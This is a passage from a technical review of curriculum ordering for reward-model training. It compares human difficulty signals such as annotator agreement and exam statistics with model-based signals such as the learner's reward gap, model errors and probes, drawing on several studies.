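Fixed orders did about as well as random order or worse, apart from one small gain. Schedules that adapted to the learner gained one to two points. They also skip problems where every answer in a group gets the same reward, which a fixed order over the whole dataset can't do. But skipping those problems isn't enough to produce the gain, because Li and colleagues' fixed-medium run also skipped them and gained almost nothing.

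Mordig and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues generated their problems and knew the exact difficulty of each one, so poor difficulty signals don't explain the null results. Their fixed schedules lacked a measure of how hard each problem was for the particular model at that moment. Inamdar and Anderson (2026), in *Level Up*, approach this by using a series of increasingly able models to find problems that become easier with ability, and report efficient gains from training on them in order.

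Training length doesn't explain the difference either. Shi and colleagues trained for about 100 updates and Mordig and colleagues for about 190 on the chains. Both runs were short, but only one showed a gain. The choice of comparison run matters more. Any schedule will look good against training on the hard problems alone, because a model can't learn if it never succeeds. That advantage largely disappears against a random mixture that includes some solvable problems.

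### What carries over to reward models

The sparse-reward argument does not apply to reward models trained on labelled pairs. Each label identifies the better answer, so under the Bradley–Terry loss the pairs the model gets most wrong give the strongest training signal. The reason for keeping a solver's success rate near 50% does not apply either, because it depends on solvers trained with GRPO and similar methods learning most from mixed results.

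Judges trained with GRPO are a partial exception. But they choose between only two answers, so even guessing gives some right and some wrong answers, and sparse rewards are a problem only where the judge is confidently wrong.

The noise argument does carry over, and it is stronger for reward models than for solvers. A checked reward on a problem that is too hard mostly wastes computation. A wrong label on a hard pair pushes the scores the wrong way. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels in a block are wrong and the model is still undecided about its pairs. Each label then pushes with a force of 0.5, and the average push in the right direction is

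$$0.5(1-\varepsilon) - 0.5\,\varepsilon = 0.5 - \varepsilon.$$

When 30% of its labels are wrong, a block of training data provides 40% as much training signal as a clean block, and at 50% it provides none on average. Mordig and colleagues used problems without label noise and found that order made no consistent difference. The best guess is therefore that easy-first order will add little for a reward model trained on maths or code pairs with verified labels.

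Forgetting may be a bigger risk for reward models than it was for the chains. Learning to spot a subtle gap in a proof gives a model no practice in telling a polite reply from a rude one, and a reward model that trains for a single pass never returns to its early pairs. If the drawbacks Zhu and colleagues describe apply, a developer should use few stages and mix some earlier pairs into each later one.

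The savings in computation mostly don't carry over to reward-model training either. AdaRFT is faster partly because the solver has to write its answers, and easy problems need shorter ones, about 200 tokens for a grade-school problem compared with 2,000 for a competition problem. A reward model only reads its pairs, so a single pass over them covers the same amount of text in any order.

Sparse rewards do affect reward models earlier, when a developer builds the training pairs by sampling solutions and checking them. If the solver has a 1% chance of solving a problem, all 16 samples will be wrong about 85% of the time, leaving no correct answer to pair with an incorrect one. The hardest problems are then mostly missing from the training data, and reordering the remaining pairs cannot replace them. To include them, the developer needs a stronger solver, more samples or solutions written by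 people.

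## Human and model difficulty signals compared

No one appears to have published a direct test of human against model signals, which would rank the same preference pairs both by people's judgements and by a model's behaviour, then train a reward model on each ranking. Lin and colleagues came closest. They found that an external model's reward gap rose with annotators' confidence, but they didn't train a reward model on the confidence ranking. The experiments that compare the two kinds of signal in training use models that answer exam questions or choose chess moves, rather than reward models.

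### Medical exam questions ranked twice

Yang, Bean and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fine-Tuning Efficiency of Human-Inspired Learning Strategies in Medical Question Answering*, fine-tuned four language models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters on 874 multiple-choice questions from Polish medical licensing exams. The models went through the questions once in the chosen order and learned to output the letter of the right answer. The human difficulty signal was the share of exam-takers who got a question wrong. The model signal was one minus the average probability that six other language models put on the right option. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four fine-tuned models, three sets of medical test questions and five runs.

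| Order of the questions | Ranked by exam-takers | Ranked by six models |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.41% | 37.41% |
| Easy to hard | 37.46% | 37.83% |
| One subject at a time, easy to hard within each | 37.45% | 37.78% |
| Cycling through subjects, getting harder | 37.48% | 38.25% |
| Cycling through subjects, ignoring difficulty | 38.07% | 38.07% |

The human ranking stayed within a tenth of a point of random order under every schedule. The model ranking beat the human ranking by 0.3 to 0.8 points, and Yang and colleagues call these leads significant at the 10% level, a loose standard. Cycling through subjects with no difficulty ranking beat five of the six curricula.

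The model ranking's lead also varies across learners. Under the plain easy-to-hard order, the lead shrinks from 0.37 points to 0.13 without the smallest learner, which scored about 20%, roughly what guessing among five options gives. The 13-billion-parameter learner did better with the human ranking, scoring 43.7% against 42.8% with the model ranking.

The study suggests that six language models ranked these questions about as usefully as the exam-takers did, but it is weaker evidence about reward models. The learners trained on single answers by supervised learning, so no reward gap was involved. The official answers were presumably reliable, which left little label noise for a human signal to detect. The model signal came from outside models, so the comparison leaves out the learner's own signal, which did best in Curriculum-RLAIF.

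### Chess puzzles and player ratings

Inamdar and Anderson sort problems by difficulty using a series of increasingly able models. In chess, they compared this method with a human signal, the puzzle ratings that a chess website calculates from players' attempts. Their learner, Maia-2, imitates human players at a chosen rating, so one model can play at ten levels of strength. A puzzle belongs to level $k$ if every weaker setting misses the best move and every setting from $k$ upwards finds it. They discarded puzzles that did not fit this pattern, then trained the weakest setting on the remaining puzzles in order of level.

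The curriculum built from model levels beat ordinary random training by 6.0% on puzzles and 9.9% on positions from games. The curriculum built from human ratings did about as well as random training. But the two curricula contained different puzzles, because only the model-based one discarded any. Training on the puzzles it kept beat the human-rating curriculum even when Inamdar and Anderson ordered them from hard to easy, so much of the gain came from the choice of puzzles. Order mattered too, since easy-to-hard beat a random order of the same puzzles.

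The model signal in this test is also partly human. Maia-2's levels imitate players of different strengths, and the average player rating of the puzzles rose from 1525 at the lowest level to 1646 at the highest. The experiment supports using a signal tied to the learner's own level rather than a general-purpose rating. Inamdar and Anderson also trained the model at each strength on one level of puzzles at a time, and the level just above its own almost always helped it most.

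Their maths experiments also favoured model signals, though the human signals they compared were weaker. On GSM8K, the model levels beat curricula based on question length and on the number of annotated solution steps. In one run with a 500-million-parameter learner, however, the model-based curriculum only matched random training on the full dataset.

### Reading difficulty from a model's internal state

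Lugoloobi and Russell make the strongest published case for human labels, using a different kind of evidence. They trained linear probes, which are simple regressions, to predict Ding and colleagues' difficulty score for a problem from a language model's internal state just after it has read the problem. They fitted the probes on 500 problems per set, tested them on held-out fifths, and repeated this for up to 60 models.

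| Problem set | Whose attempts set the difficulty | Best rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AMC (school maths contests) | People | 0.88 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | People | 0.81 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | Language models | 0.58 |

Lugoloobi and Russell then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO and refitted the probes as it improved. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. The probe for the human scores held steady or improved, while the probe for the model-based scores lost up to half its strength in the early and middle layers. They conclude that human annotations provide a stable difficulty signal and that automated estimates become misaligned as models improve.

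The comparison has a serious confound, because no problem in it carries both kinds of score. AMC mixes contests of very different levels, and a probe can probably get far by recognising which contest a problem came from. GSM8K contains only grade-school problems, which leaves less real difference to detect. Noise in the scores matters as well. If a share $R$ of the variation in a set of scores reflects real differences in difficulty, a predictor's correlation with those scores is about

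$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R}.$$

The ratio of 0.58 to 0.88 is 0.66, and its square is 0.43. If $R$ for the GSM8K scores were 43% of its value for the AMC scores, noise alone would explain the gap, regardless of who supplied the attempts.

The GRPO result has a similar problem. The training data was competition maths from MATH, which resembles AMC far more than GSM8K, so the probe results may reflect the subject of the training data rather than the source of the scores. The scores stayed fixed during the run, while the model's internal state became worse at predicting one set of them. The tracking also used only one random seed, and no one trained a model on a curriculum based on either signal, so the study doesn't show which ranking would teach better. It does show that a language model's internal state carries a good deal of information about what people find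 hard.

### How well models' ratings match people's

The comparison so far lacks a control set of questions with both human and model difficulty scores. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide one in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, using four exams with difficulty measured from real test-takers. They asked 21 language models, up to GPT-5, to rate each question's difficulty with the correct answer in view. Separately, they had the models take the exams and used item response theory to estimate difficulty from the models' errors. The table gives rank correlations with human difficulty. Its last column shows, for the third of questions hardest for people, the share that at least 90% of the models answered correctly.

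| Exam | Questions | Models' ratings (average) | Models' errors | Hard for people, trivial for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 32.2% |

In Li and colleagues' results, models' errors and models' difficulty ratings track human difficulty equally well on average, at 0.28, though the paper concludes that errors do worse. Errors do worse only than the best raters' ratings, such as GPT-4.1's, which averaged 0.44. GPT-5 is a stronger solver, but its ratings averaged 0.34.

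These correlations are too low for one ranking to replace the other. Suppose both difficulty scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions and a developer splits each ranking into four equal stages. At a correlation of 0.28, about 38% of the examples in the hardest stage of the human ranking would also be in the hardest stage of the model ranking, compared with 25% by chance.

The models' difficulty ratings were also poor predictors of which questions they themselves got wrong. Li and colleagues measured how often a model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right. The average was 56%, where chance would give 50%. For a curriculum, a model's performance on a problem is therefore better evidence of difficulty than its rating of the problem.

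Models predict human difficulty better by comparing questions in pairs than by rating each one directly. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, asked six open models which of two medical exam questions would be harder for the candidates, and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the answers. The best judge's scores had rank correlations with human difficulty of 0.42 on one exam and 0.44 on another, against 0.35 and 0.41 for the same model's direct ratings. Ten to fifteen comparisons per question gave about 95% of the benefit of forty. The probability a model put on the right option was also a better predictor than whether it answered correctly, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.39 for the best models against 0.27 on both exams. Yang and colleagues used this probability as their model signal. If the figures carry over to the Polish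 exam, their human and model rankings differed a great deal, and the small difference in results means that neither order mattered much.

Evidence on code is limited and unfavourable to direct model ratings. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) asked GPT-4o to classify 1,825 LeetCode problems as easy, medium or hard. It matched the site's label 37.75% of the time, while random guessing would match about a third. A simpler statistical model, trained on features of the problems, reached 86%. The comparison favoured the simpler model, which had learned from labelled examples while GPT-4o had not. Still, sorting coding prompts by GPT-4o's ratings would have produced an order close to random.

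*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between the words models missed and those human solvers missed on the New York Times Spelling Bee, a word puzzle. Larger size brought almost no improvement among four models of one family.

*RIDE* (2025) suggests one reason why models' errors differ from people's. It rewrites maths problems to make them harder for models, using difficulty scores estimated from 35 models. Accuracy fell even on rewrites that changed the wording but not the reasoning, from 80.0% to 68.6% on easy problems and from 62.5% to 43.8% on hard ones. Wording that a person would barely notice can thus make a problem rank as harder for a model. This is not necessarily a fault in a curriculum, since the wording does make the problem harder for the model.

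Experts' guesses are a poor substitute for either signal. In *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (Zotos, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), three professors predicted what share of students would correctly answer true-or-false questions on machine learning. The professors could barely tell easy questions from hard ones, and Google's Gemini 2.5 did better.

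### Fit, stability, cost and circularity

Toborek and colleagues observe that difficulty measures differ in whose difficulty they capture, what information they need and how well they transfer between settings. These differences create practical trade-offs when training a reward model.

A model signal fits the learner better than a human one if it comes from the learner or a similar model. The chess results and the learner's own gap in Curriculum-RLAIF support this. A large external model does not have this advantage. Most medical questions would be easy for a panel of strong models, so the panel could not rank them by difficulty for a weak learner. Telling the models to answer as weak students does not solve this. When Li and colleagues tried it, the models' accuracy usually changed by less than a point.

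Human signals are more stable than model signals because a problem's record among students stays the same when a new model comes out. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) notes that a ranking based on model failures depends on which models the developer chose. Such a ranking also stops being useful once those models stop failing. In Li and colleagues' panel, at least 90% of the models already solved three quarters of the medical questions.

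Sun and colleagues avoid this by keeping the original panel of models and their estimated abilities fixed, running the panel on each new problem, and fitting only that problem's difficulty. New problems are therefore on the same scale as the old ones. This stability is useful for comparing datasets or reusing a ranking, but it is a drawback for tracking a learner, because which problems are hard for it should change as it trains.

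Model signals are usually cheaper than human ones, but the saving depends on where the labels come from. The difficulty scores for the 667 medical licensing questions come from more than 300 students per question, or over 200,000 answers, while running 21 models through the same questions once takes about 14,000 answers. For preference pairs, however, annotators who already label them can record their confidence at almost no extra cost. Model signals save the most when a program or another model supplies the labels, because a human signal would then require people to read every pair just to rank its difficulty.

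The main weakness of model signals is that they are circular when one model both labels the pairs and ranks their difficulty. Using several models helps less than one might hope, because capable models agreed with one another more than with the students in Li and colleagues' study. A second, independently trained model can at least expose conflicts with the labels. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, an independent reward model scored the rejected answer higher in a non-negligible share of pairs, including in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. A dataset of code preferences had fewer such conflicts, possibly because missing features and syntax errors are easy to spot. Human signals have a milder form of this circularity when annotators are confidently wrong.

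### A pair on which the signals disagree

Agreement among people is evidence that a label can be trusted, whereas the gap between the reward model's scores for two responses is evidence of what the model has already learned.

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list. The first answer sorts a copy of the list and returns the middle value. The second sorts the original list, which changes the order of the caller's data. Both answers pass tests that check only the returned number. Five programmers compare them, and all five prefer the first. The reward model in training gives the first answer a score of 1.3 and the second 1.5, a gap of −0.2.

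This pair would appear in the first stage of a curriculum ranked by annotator agreement, but near the end of one ranked by the learner's gap. A developer who prunes pairs with negative gaps would discard it.

To compare the votes with the learner's reward gap, assume that any level of agreement among programmers was equally likely before the votes came in. After $k$ of $n$ votes for the recorded winner, the best estimate of the share who agree is $\frac{k+1}{n+2}$, here 6/7 or 86%. The reward gap that matches this share is $\ln 6 = 1.79$, so the learner's gap is about 2 too low. The table sets this pair beside its opposite, two correct explanations of the function, one in bullet points and one in prose. Three of five people chose the bulleted explanation, and the learner gives it a much higher reward.

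| | Median function | Bullets or prose |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the recorded winner | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Estimated share who agree | 86% | 57% |
| Gap that matches this share | 1.79 | 0.29 |
| Learner's gap | −0.2 | 2.5 |
| Place by human agreement | Early | Late |
| Place by the learner's gap | Late | Early |
| Change that people's choices call for | Widen the gap (push of 0.41) | Narrow it (push of 0.35) |

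The push is the difference between the estimated share and the probability that the learner gives to the recorded choice. The median pair is worth training on because its label is sound and the learner gets it wrong. The pair with the bullets teaches little, and training on its recorded label would widen a gap that is already too large. Ranking by the learner's gap alone would put the pair with the bullets ahead of the median pair. Annotator agreement alone orders these two pairs correctly, but it can't distinguish the median pair from one that is equally clear to people and that the learner has already mastered.

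A better test for the median function would check whether the caller's list had changed. That would determine the label without annotators, so the human signal would lose its main use. The learner's own gap is therefore the more sensible default for maths and code with thorough checks. But where a program can't check the work, as with proofs and code quality, a developer who ranks by that gap alone has no protection against wrong labels among the hardest examples.

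### Combining the two

One way to combine the two signals is to use human judgments to choose which pairs to keep and the learner's own signals to decide when to train on them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a version of the first part at very large scale. It trained a "gold" reward model only on pairs that people had verified, then kept an unverified pair only if its original label agreed with the gold model and also with either a language-model judge or the project's best current reward model. About 5 million pairs passed.

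This filter extends limited human checking to data that no person has read, but it also carries over the gold model's errors. If the gold model misjudged the median function, the filter would discard a correctly labelled pair that the final reward model needed. The developers used the agreement to filter the data, not to order it from easy to hard.

Other hybrids use a small set of human difficulty scores to predict difficulty across a larger dataset. Xiong and colleagues trained a regression on 466 medical questions with known difficulty, using the models' comparisons and answers and simple features of the text. Its predictions had a rank correlation with the human scores of 0.45 on 201 new questions and 0.49 on a second exam. Claude Opus 5 did about as well by rating the same questions directly, at 0.44 and 0.49. Zotos and colleagues needed only 42 questions with known results to predict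 difficulty from models' uncertainty more accurately than Gemini did by estimating it directly.

Lugoloobi and Russell's probes could serve the same purpose, since a probe fitted to 500 problems with human scores can rate a new problem in a single pass. All of these methods still predict what is hard for people, which may differ from what is hard for the model being trained.

People can also check only the model ratings that seem doubtful. Ehara (2026), in *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, had two language models rate the difficulty of 10,004 English sentences for learners, then predicted which ratings a human expert would dispute. The method embeds the sentences with a separate model and looks for ratings that don't fit the overall direction from easy to hard. For one of the two models, an expert disagreed with all 20 of the ratings that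 the method flagged most strongly. Over the full list, the method did only slightly better than chance, ranking a disputed rating as more doubtful than an undisputed one 54% to 61% of the time, depending on the model and the expert. It could therefore find a few bad ratings to re-check but could not clean a whole ranking.

For preference pairs, a developer can use a simpler rule, ranking the pairs by the learner's gap and sending people only those with strongly negative gaps, where the gap can't distinguish a wrong label from a mistake by the learner. If 5% of 80,000 pairs fall in that group, having three annotators judge each one would take 12,000 judgements, compared with 240,000 for the full set. Pairs whose labels the annotators confirm can go into a late stage of training, and the developer can correct or drop the rest. Pairs that both the labeller and the learner get wrong have large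 positive gaps, so this check would miss them unless the developer also sent people a random sample of the pairs with large positive gaps.
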